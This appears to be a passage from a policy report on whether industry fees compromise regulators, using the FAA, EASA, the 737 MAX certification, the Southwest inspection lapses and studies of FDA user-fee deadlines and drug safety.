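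Most of the evidence for a backlog at the FAA comes from people who wanted it to have more money, including the FAA itself in its 2027 budget request. Viola said the agency was short of staff to approve simulators and training courses even before the shutdown, and had a large backlog of regulations and technical standards. The backlog of regulations and standards can slow certification even if the FAA has enough engineers for its projects, because designs without a general standard need their own special conditions or exemptions.

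Both agencies have therefore shown signs of strain in ordinary years, but the evidence does not show which one keeps applicants waiting longer. A difference in waiting times would also be hard to interpret, because some projects are slow for reasons unrelated to staffing.

### The long certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 7

The 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of Boeing's 737 MAX, first flew in March 2018. The FAA (2026) approved it on 3 August 2026, after what it called almost a decade of extensive review. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, dates the start of the certification programme to 2018, about eight years before approval. For comparison, EASA certified the Airbus A321XLR, also a new version of an existing airliner, in July 2024 after five years.

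Shutdowns explain very little of the delay. The three shutdowns between the first flight and the approval lasted 82 days in total, less than 3 percent of the time. Even if all work on the aircraft had stopped on those days and some of the backlogs had lasted for months, most of the eight years would remain unexplained.

The main causes of the delay in certifying the 737 MAX 7 were technical problems and closer scrutiny after two crashes of the larger MAX 8 killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA required changes to the plane's flight-control software and the system that alerts the crew to faults. Boeing also had to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

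The specific design changes support the FAA's account, although the agency has an interest in presenting a long review as a careful one. Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner business, also mentioned technical challenges, along with the pandemic and the move to new certification processes. Neither blamed a lack of money. The FAA earned no more from the extra years, so it had no financial reason to prolong the review.

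Staffing may still have played a part. After the crashes, the FAA itself did or directly reviewed more of the safety-critical work, including the analysis of flight controls and of how pilots respond to warnings. This required more of its own specialists, who also had other projects to review. More FAA engineers might have shortened some stages, but Boeing would still have had to redesign the anti-ice system.

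## What inquiries and audits say about dependence on industry

After the two 737 MAX crashes, several official inquiries found serious faults in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. An inquiry a decade earlier had found similar faults in its oversight of Southwest Airlines. The FAA does not rely on fees from either company for its funding, so these cases show how a regulator can become dependent on industry in other ways.

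### Southwest Airlines as a customer

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. In March 2007 Southwest discovered it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told the FAA the next day, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

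Southwest should have grounded the aircraft at once, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline did not insist on it. The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to report the violation under a voluntary programme that would spare it a penalty. Over eight days the airline flew the aircraft on 1,451 more flights, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five of them.

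The inspector general concluded that the FAA office overseeing Southwest Airlines had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with the airline. Southwest had violated four safety directives eight times since December 2006, and the FAA kept accepting its reports without making sure it had fixed the underlying problem. Southwest's liaison with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the office's principal inspector and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

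The inspector general also criticised the FAA's idea of who its customers were. In 2003 the agency announced a Customer Service Initiative that defined customers as the people and companies that asked it for certification and other services. Managers appeared to treat airlines as the main customer of safety oversight, ahead of passengers. The Washington Times (2008) reported that at a congressional hearing in April 2008, an FAA inspector directed much of his criticism at the initiative, and several inspectors said top managers had threatened to fire them for complaining too aggressively.

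Critics of fees worry that a regulator will start to see the firms that pay it as customers. The FAA came to see airlines that way while Congress set its budget, so fees are not necessary for such a view, though they might strengthen it.

A shortage of money explains little of the Southwest case. When the airline reported its violation, FAA inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections of Southwest for at least five years. Missed inspections are one sign of underfunding, but the inspector general blamed poor management controls. For example, a single inspector could accept and close an airline's report of its own violation without a supervisor's review. The inspector general's April 2008 testimony, *Safety Challenges*, listed the loss of experienced staff as a separate problem. More inspectors might have caught the missed checks sooner, but they would not have stopped a colleague from letting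 the aircraft fly.

The FAA agreed to carry out six of the inspector general's eight recommendations in full. It rejected a proposal to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines and partly accepted another for an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns.

Similar complaints about Southwest arose a decade later. The FAA accepted many whistleblowers' claims about its oversight of the airline, including interference by its own senior leaders from 2018 to 2020, according to AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines*. Both cases concern airline inspections, which national authorities mostly handle in Europe, so they are better evidence about the FAA's management than about aircraft certification.

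### Too few engineers for the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

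Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned to study the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, described an FAA office with far too few people to oversee Boeing. The office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. It was responsible for about 1,500 Boeing employees who could make findings for the FAA, or more than 60 for each engineer. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of certification.

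The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the 737 MAX project went on. In 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too. House staff concluded that a shortage of FAA employees had led to this delegation.

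More FAA engineers would have helped only if they had received the right information. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed to the plan. Four employees in that role also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and that the pilot had found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. House staff found no evidence that any of the four employees told the FAA about the test.

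The Department of Transportation's inspector general put more emphasis on procedure. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology on existing aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A better-staffed office using the same guidance could also have failed to understand those assessments in time.

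The same inspector general audit found that the FAA continued to struggle with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In 2015, auditors had found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many people it needed to oversee companies with delegated authority. Without one, the agency could not show Congress how large the shortage was, so at least part of the problem was poor planning.

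### Pressure on managers and engineers

The strongest evidence of capture in the House investigation is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. For example, the experts thought Boeing's designs for rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787 were potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules. Several career officials documented such decisions, and House staff wrote that managers had made them at Boeing's behest.

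This evidence would probably not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires a lasting shift in policy. Two named disputes are too few to show such a shift, and managers sometimes have good reasons to disagree with their engineers. House staff also examined only Boeing's delegated unit, so they could not show that the FAA treated Boeing better than other manufacturers.

A survey of the FAA's safety organisation suggests that the problem went beyond two disputes. In the Aircraft Certification Service, 56 percent of respondents thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the whole safety organisation, 52 percent of respondents thought it did not devote enough people and resources to safety. Only a quarter of the organisation's 7,147 employees responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Even so, 71 percent of respondents said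 their immediate manager supported safety, so most were not complaining about everything, and their distrust was mainly of senior leaders.

In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Calvin Scovel, then the Transportation Department's inspector general, told senators in 2019 that his auditors had reviewed four earlier internal company audits from 2013 and 2014, two at Boeing and two at Bell Helicopter. All four recorded employees' concerns about pressure that could lead them to rush safety-critical tasks to meet production schedules, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023).

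Pressure to avoid delays can be strong even when the regulator earns nothing from finishing a project. At Boeing, it came from competition with the Airbus A320neo. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests even after the crashes. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the FAA was running them to decide whether the aircraft could fly again. The staff also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. The FAA did become stricter with Boeing in many ways after the crashes, but apparently not in every test. A Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, had ordered the Senate investigation, so criticism of the FAA came from both parties.

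### The cost of ending delegation

If a shortage of staff pushes the FAA to rely on manufacturers, Congress could pay for more staff. The usual reply is Elwell's estimate that this would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Both numbers are in the transcript of the March 2019 hearing, but Elwell did not say that the $1.8 billion was an annual cost. The words "a year" appear in press reports, including the Associated Press's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019).

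The annual reading is almost certainly right. Dividing the cost by the number of employees gives

$1.8 billion ÷ 10,000 = $180,000 each,

which is close to the average of about $208,000 a year per full-time equivalent in the FAA's 2027 request. Elwell did not explain how the agency had arrived at 10,000. That is more people than its whole safety organisation employs now.

His estimate also answers an extreme question, because it covers the end of all delegation, including routine work that few people want FAA engineers to repeat. Suppose instead that the FAA replaced only the 1,500 Boeing employees, one for one. At the 2027 average, that would cost

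1,500 × $208,000 = $312 million a year,

or about four fifths of what the Aircraft Certification Service received for 2026. Doubling the 24 engineers in the office that oversees Boeing would cost only about $5 million a year. The shortage that the reviewers described was therefore small compared with the FAA's budget, although the agency would still have to find, train and keep the engineers.

### Whether tight budgets cause dependence

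At the 2019 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal accused the FAA of doing "safety on the cheap" by leaving too much to manufacturers. The argument is that a small budget limits how many engineers the FAA can employ, so it delegates more as aircraft become more complex. Its engineers then see less of the detailed work and lose the knowledge they need to question the manufacturer, so they have to rely on it even more the next time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives this argument some support. Its members thought FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had been too little involved.

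Defenders of delegation reply that it gives the FAA knowledge as well as labour. In testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA said that delegation lets it draw on outside technical expertise and has existed in some form since the 1920s. The engineers who designed a system usually understand it better than anyone the FAA could hire. A larger budget would therefore not end delegation, though it could give the FAA enough engineers to check the delegated work.

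Congress has also encouraged delegation for reasons other than saving money. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegated authority. The committee's recommendations led to plans to improve and expand delegation. In 2018 another law directed the FAA to delegate more certification tasks. Industry exerted its influence here through legislation and advisory committees, as Stigler would have expected.

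Elwell told senators in writing that the Aircraft Certification Service had the resources to hire enough staff "under current processes". Those processes already included extensive delegation, so his answer shows only that the FAA thought it had enough resources for the work it had not delegated. The inspector general's later finding that engineering resources were limited is more convincing, because Elwell was defending his own agency.

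EASA, which gets most of its money from fees, also delegates. Elwell said at the hearing that it used delegation much more than the FAA did. He gave no figures, and the comparison is hard because delegation has a different legal basis in Europe. But if he was roughly right, tight appropriations cannot be the main reason for delegation. Fees would not remove every limit on staff either, since the EU budget caps EASA's posts even when its income grows.

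Boeing offers a small, recent test of how much delegation affects production quality. When the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, it said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks for eight months, and the FAA saw comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates.

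Alternating the weeks made this a fairer comparison than most, because both groups were checking similar aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing knew the results would affect whether it got the task back, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. The work was also the last step in production, checking whether a finished aircraft matches an approved design. That is much more routine than judging whether new software is safe, and the worst failures on the 737 MAX concerned the software.

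### What the 737 MAX reveals about EASA

EASA had little commercial reason to be lenient with the 737 MAX, because Boeing competes with Europe's Airbus. Yet before the crashes, its specialists agreed with the FAA's on a central question, how much training pilots of the previous 737 would need. Elwell said the FAA evaluated this jointly with EASA and the Canadian authority. The evaluation pilots, drawn from several authorities, agreed unanimously that a computer-based course was enough and that no extra flight training was needed. They did not test MCAS separately.

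The authorities probably agreed because they had the same incomplete information and the same established way of comparing two aircraft. Simple capture by Boeing is a poor explanation for their agreement, though capture may still explain other FAA decisions, in which managers overruled experts who had the relevant facts.

The European Union, China and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Elwell said that the FAA had waited for data linking the two crashes, and that several countries that had already grounded the aircraft then asked the FAA what data it had. Scovel, by contrast, suggested that other regulators had removed the risk first, while the FAA kept looking for evidence. EASA also reviewed the aircraft separately before letting it return to service in Europe.

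These decisions show that a regulator funded largely by fees can be strict with a large manufacturer. They are much weaker evidence of whether EASA would be equally strict with Airbus, which is based in Europe and probably pays EASA far more. A better test would be a serious dispute in which the FAA, while validating an Airbus design, rejected something EASA had accepted.

EASA's financial audits cannot show whether dependence on industry fees affects certification decisions, because an invoice can be correct even if an engineer was lenient with the company that paid it.

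### Other causes of dependence

Staff move between regulators and industry regardless of how the regulator is funded. Elwell left the FAA in 2008 for the Aerospace Industries Association, moved to an airline association in 2013 and returned to the FAA in 2017. Such a career gives an official useful knowledge of the industry and does not show that any particular decision was biased. The Southwest case was more troubling because the former inspector went straight into a job dealing with his old office. The inspector general recommended that inspectors wait perhaps two years before taking such a job, which would cost taxpayers very little.

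Inspectors can form personal ties with industry without changing jobs. In 2018 the inspector general reported that an FAA inspector had developed a personal relationship with the head of the flight test programme at American Airlines. The inspector appeared to favour the airline when colleagues raised safety concerns, and worked with the airline to suppress further complaints.

Pay is harder to separate from funding. Manufacturers and regulators compete for the same specialists. Elwell acknowledged that the FAA finds it difficult to keep employees when the industry is doing well, and EASA has to compete with Airbus for engineers. An engineer who hopes to work for Boeing one day may also hesitate to annoy it. Higher salaries would help with both problems, but either fees or Congress could fund them.

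Governments may also want their own manufacturers to succeed, and neither funding system removes their interest in jobs and exports. The FAA let Boeing build the 737 MAX without a crew-alerting system that had been common in new airliner types since 1982, after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. House staff thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. But cost can be a legitimate reason for an exception, and a regulator might accept the same argument from a foreign company. The regulation that sets EASA's fees mentions the competitiveness of EU industry.

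Reliance on company data probably mattered most in the 737 MAX case. Boeing designed MCAS, ran the tests and knew about a pilot's slow reaction in the simulator. It did not have to share that result with the FAA, and House staff argued that the law should require companies to disclose such information. A disclosure rule with penalties would be useful under any funding system, because FAA engineers cannot ask about a test they do not know exists. More money would help them examine only the information the agency received.

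### Why influence is hard to detect

American manufacturers paid the FAA almost nothing, so the American inquiries could not have found that manufacturers' fees had swayed a certification decision. They therefore cannot rule out that fees sway decisions at EASA. The inquiries do show that most of the behaviour people fear from fees can occur without them.

Influence from fees would leave few traces. A manager who worried about losing income would have no reason to write it down. An engineer might accept weak evidence without knowing why the manager had pressed for a quick answer, and the file would record an ordinary technical judgement. Even when investigators find that managers overruled an engineer, they still have to separate the effect of fees from the effects of friendship, career hopes, national interest and honest disagreement.

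Statistics could help show whether regulators favor the companies that pay them most, but large certification projects are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator accepts disputed evidence from small companies 60 percent of the time and from its largest payers 70 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 350 disputed findings from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, the difference might not show favoritism, because large companies may employ better engineers and submit stronger evidence.

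Investigators learned so much about the 737 MAX because 346 people had died in crashes. House staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, held two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers. A regulator would be unlikely to face a similar inquiry if it were slightly more lenient in its findings for its largest payer on aircraft that never crashed.

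## What studies of other fee-funded regulators found

EASA and the FAA certify too few large airliners for statistics to reveal much. Drug regulators approve dozens of new medicines a year, so researchers could study the effects when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how it was funded. Congress paid for the FDA's drug reviews until 1992, when it let the agency charge drug companies as well.

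### Fees in return for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire more staff. In return, the FDA would try to decide on applications by set dates. By law, the fees add to Congress's appropriation and cannot replace it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

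The FDA has a deadline for reviewing each drug application, counted from when the company submits it. At first the agency had 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that might significantly improve on existing treatments. Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA aims to meet the deadline for nine out of ten applications.

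No law requires the FDA to meet its drug review deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, points out that the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for its staff if it missed them. The fee law lasts only five years at a time, so Congress and the companies can regularly reconsider the arrangement.

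The companies also negotiate the targets. FDA teams held 70 closed meetings with drug company executives and lobbyists between September 2015 and January 2016, according to *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. Drug makers were then paying for almost three quarters of the agency's work on prescription drugs, which cost about $1.1 billion in 2015.

After the talks, the FDA lists its promises in a "commitment letter". *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article calling for reform of the FDA, argues that shorter reviews have made the agency's relationship with industry more cooperative. But it also suggests using the fee laws to change the FDA's priorities, since a commitment letter can include work on safety as well as speed.

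Aircraft manufacturers have less leverage over EASA, because the European Commission sets their fees and EASA keeps its fee income even if it finishes a project late. The American studies therefore examine a riskier arrangement, in which the companies that pay the regulator also bargain with it over how fast it should work.

### Faster reviews and their benefits

Reviews became much faster after 1992. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times had already been falling by 1.7 percent a year before the law, and at that pace they would have reached 20.4 months by 2002. The law's share of the improvement is therefore

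(20.4 − 14.2) ÷ (24.2 − 14.2) = 62 percent,

or roughly two thirds, as the researchers put it. Most of the effect came in the first five years. The estimate depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate how much consumers and drug companies gained from getting drugs to market sooner. They put the combined gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

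To estimate the harm, they counted the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted in the first ten years of the fee programme and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the law had caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even on those assumptions, the largest estimated loss was about 56,000 years of life, 84,000 fewer than the smallest estimated gain. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $16.6 billion.

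The upper limit on harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale but later needed serious warnings, so it is less extreme than it looks. The life years are converted from economic value, not counted from patients who lived longer. The study makes a good case that the whole bargain was worthwhile, but it does not show that the money had to come from drug companies, since Congress could have hired the same reviewers with tax money.

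### Approvals just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter has led much of the research on whether the FDA's review deadlines made drugs less safe. He published the first study, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in 2008, then corrected its figures after FDA officials found mistakes in the data. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

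Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few wrong dates could change the result. Carpenter admitted the mistakes but said that the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

In the more thorough 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues first examined when the FDA had approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Priority drugs submitted before the fee law showed no such peak.

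For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months. After Congress changed the deadline to 10 months, approvals in the tenth month became much more likely. That shift is hard to explain except as a response to the deadline.

The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 drugs from the fee era after they went on sale. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. The results use odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

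- The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline.
- The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.
- These drugs also had significantly more safety alerts.
- Companies stopped selling particular dosage forms somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

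These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they lacked time to debate applications, and the inspectors found that staff rushed to finish labels at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. But for approvals just before a deadline, the researchers found a significant drop in committee reviews in only one of their two models.

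Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and use all the available time on the doubtful ones. Drugs approved at the deadline would then be riskier even if nobody had rushed. Controlling for a drug's novelty and the disease it treats reduces this problem, but cannot account for everything that made a reviewer hesitate.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the study's main critics, said in *Time Enough for Safety* that its data contained several clear errors and its analysis left out obvious factors. After they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 study, so the critics had a stake in the dispute, but other researchers can still check the corrected dates.

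Studies that compare drugs from before and after the fee law also disagree. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. Cassie Frank, a Harvard physician who led another study, concluded that more dangerous drugs were "slipping through", according to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Such comparisons are a weak test of deadlines because much else about drugs and safety monitoring changed over the same decades.

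There is therefore strong evidence that deadlines affect when the FDA approves drugs, but the evidence that they make the drugs less safe is suggestive but disputed.

### Separating the money from the deadlines

Congress introduced the fees and the deadlines in the same law, so simply comparing the years before and after 1992 cannot separate their effects.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 extra FDA staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source, which suggests that taxpayer funding could have produced most of the extra speed.

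The rate of 3.3 months saved per 100 extra staff cannot hold for every increase. The FDA's drug centre grew by more than 1,300 people between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have shortened reviews by about 45 months, far more than the average review originally took. The first extra reviewers probably cleared a queue, leaving less waiting time for later ones to remove.

Deadlines can also cause trouble even when no money depends on them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined more than 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators issued 18.6 percent of them in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. American approvals rose before Thanksgiving but not the Lunar New Year, while Asian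 approvals showed the opposite pattern.

None of these regulators had a formal quota to fill by December. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a rush to meet an annual budget target would have produced a peak that month. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a natural break. The December peak was higher in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December.

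Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The researchers found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated or that companies had timed their applications to arrive then. Reports of side effects are a poor measure of safety, because doctors and patients fail to report many side effects and widely used drugs receive more reports. The researchers also could not measure how much patients gained from earlier access.

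If the pattern is real, a regulator can rush even without fees. Sidney Wolfe, who founded the Health Research Group at the advocacy organisation Public Citizen, was a prominent critic of the fee law. Even he thought that its effect went beyond the money to the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with it.

Regulators can also speed up approvals by working with companies earlier instead of compressing the final review. ITIF, an American technology think tank, drew this lesson in *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) from a new study of the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" programme, which gives developers of promising drugs more guidance during clinical trials. Early involvement is closer to how aircraft certification works.

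*Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a 2025 article on food safety, reports that the FDA's food programme, which has no such fees, lost 89 employees in federal job cuts, and that critics had already accused it of failing to carry out essential safety reviews. The article proposes charging companies for reviews of food additives, on the grounds that Congress is unlikely to provide more money. It doesn't compare the food programme with the drug programme, so it is better evidence of underfunding than of what fees would achieve.

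### The next renewal

The current fee law expires on 30 September 2027. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that in August 2026 the FDA published its proposed commitments for the 2028 to 2032 financial years. According to the law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, Congress still has to pass the renewal, which would be the seventh.

Hobbs (2026), in the drug-industry column *Watchdog Wednesday*, described the deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter, cost less and include less hiring than the one before. Fee deals therefore do not have to keep growing. The FDA's separate agreement with medical device makers will focus on making reviews more consistent rather than shorter, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

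Two of the proposals for drugs deal with the end of the review, where Carpenter's team suspected the problem was. The FDA would comment on a drug's label one or two months before the deadline and be more open about its late requests for information. The agency would also meet companies before they apply and after it inspects their factories, so they could fix manufacturing problems sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports all these proposals. Drug companies want fewer surprises near the deadline and patients benefit from a careful label, so their interests mostly align here.

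The Chamber also reports that the median approval time is now 12 months for a standard drug and eight for a priority one. Since 2012, the FDA has counted its review deadlines for most new drugs from about two months after submission, so those medians fall almost exactly on the deadlines. The FDA still seems to pace its reviews to meet them.

If Congress let the user fee law lapse, the FDA would lose most of the money for its drug reviews. That gives drug companies a strong position in the negotiations, but a lapse would also hurt them by delaying their applications. A senior FDA official said after the November 2026 midterm elections that the results were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Hobbs expected the new Democratic majority to defend normal procedure at the FDA but to hold more hearings on the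 industry.

### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) depends on fees more than EASA does. Fees provide about 91.5 percent of its €615.5 million budget for 2026, compared with two thirds at EASA, and the EU contributes 8.2 percent, according to the EMA's *Funding*. Companies pay for application reviews, advice before they apply and safety monitoring after approval.

The EMA will pass on €240.4 million, or 39 percent of its budget, to national medicines regulators, whose experts carry out much of the scientific work. This spreads the dependence on fees to them, because a national regulator that wants the income has a reason to seek more reviews. But the money does not depend on a favourable opinion, and the EMA only makes a recommendation to the European Commission, which grants the approval.

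The paid advice is more delicate, because a scientist who has told a company how to design its trials may find it awkward to reject the results later. In 2019 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, suggested that the EMA separate, as far as possible, the experts who advise a company from those who later evaluate its drug. Aircraft certification has the same difficulty, because EASA's engineers agree a manufacturer's test plan and then judge the resulting evidence. They would do both even if taxpayers funded all of EASA's work.

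The EMA has 210 days for a standard review and 150 for an accelerated one. Cohen and colleagues found a December surge in approvals across a group of foreign regulators that included the EMA. But the group also included regulators with quite different funding, so the surge is not evidence against the EMA's fees in particular. The EMA gets nine tenths of its money from industry, which shows that a regulator can operate with that much industry funding. To find out whether the fees make it more lenient, researchers would need to compare its decisions with those of a similar publicly funded regulator.

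### Aviation authorities in Britain, Australia and New Zealand

Reviews of other aviation authorities are closer to the subject, but they rely on testimony and audits, not on statistics.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority gets almost all its safety funding from charges on the companies and people it regulates. It took back design certification from EASA when Britain left the European system at the end of 2020.

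The authority's best-known dispute over charges concerned who should pay them rather than which applicants should be approved. In the mid-2000s large airlines complained that they were subsidising the oversight of smaller operators. When the authority moved to reduce the subsidy, private and light aviation groups protested that they could not afford the new charges, and the House of Commons Transport Committee heard their complaints. Theory predicts this kind of lobbying over the formula for surveillance fees and levies.

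In its 2006 report, the committee was much more worried about EASA, which was then running its first deficit. It urged the British government not to give EASA any more responsibilities until the agency could manage them. Members of Parliament thus saw more danger in a fee-funded agency that was short of money than in one that had depended on industry charges for decades.

Australia funds its Civil Aviation Safety Authority through a tax on aviation fuel used for domestic flights, an appropriation and fees for particular services. In 2014 an independent panel chaired by David Forsyth, an aviation executive, reviewed the authority for the government. The panel thought the country's safety record was good but found that the relationship between the regulator and the industry had become adversarial, and called for more trust and cooperation.

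That is almost the opposite of what happened at the FAA office that had grown too close to Southwest. The industry's complaints are not conclusive, since companies may call a strict inspector adversarial. But mixed funding clearly did not make the Australian authority too friendly in the eyes of the companies that help pay for it. It also did not protect the authority from the pandemic downturn, when fuel tax income fell with air traffic and the government had to add money.

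New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority relies mainly on passenger levies and fees, with a little public money. In 2010 the country's auditor-general reported that the authority still had weaknesses in how it certified and monitored airlines and other operators, which auditors had first raised in 1997. The levy was fairly steady over that period, so the problems probably owed more to management than to a lack of money.

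These reviews are useful on costs, service and management, but they provide little evidence about capture because none of them tested whether large payers received more lenient findings than small ones.

### What carries over to aircraft certification

The finding on staff is the one that best applies to aircraft certification. A regulator with more engineers should have shorter queues, whoever pays their salaries. The gain would probably be smaller than at the FDA, because the manufacturer's own work takes up much of the time in a certification project, as it did with the 737 MAX 7.

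The findings on formal deadlines apply only partly to aircraft certification. EASA's fees do not depend on meeting a deadline, and the five-year limit on applications for large aircraft mainly puts pressure on the manufacturer. But if a legislature or the industry offered an aviation authority more money in return for fixed review times, the American drug studies would be a direct warning.

Aviation also has far fewer large applicants, so favouritism is harder to detect. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs from companies of many sizes. They attributed large companies' faster approvals mainly to two innocent causes: the FDA knew those companies better, and it favoured the first drugs for a disease. At EASA, Airbus is probably both the largest payer and the most familiar applicant, so a researcher could hardly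 separate the effect of its fees from the effect of its familiarity.

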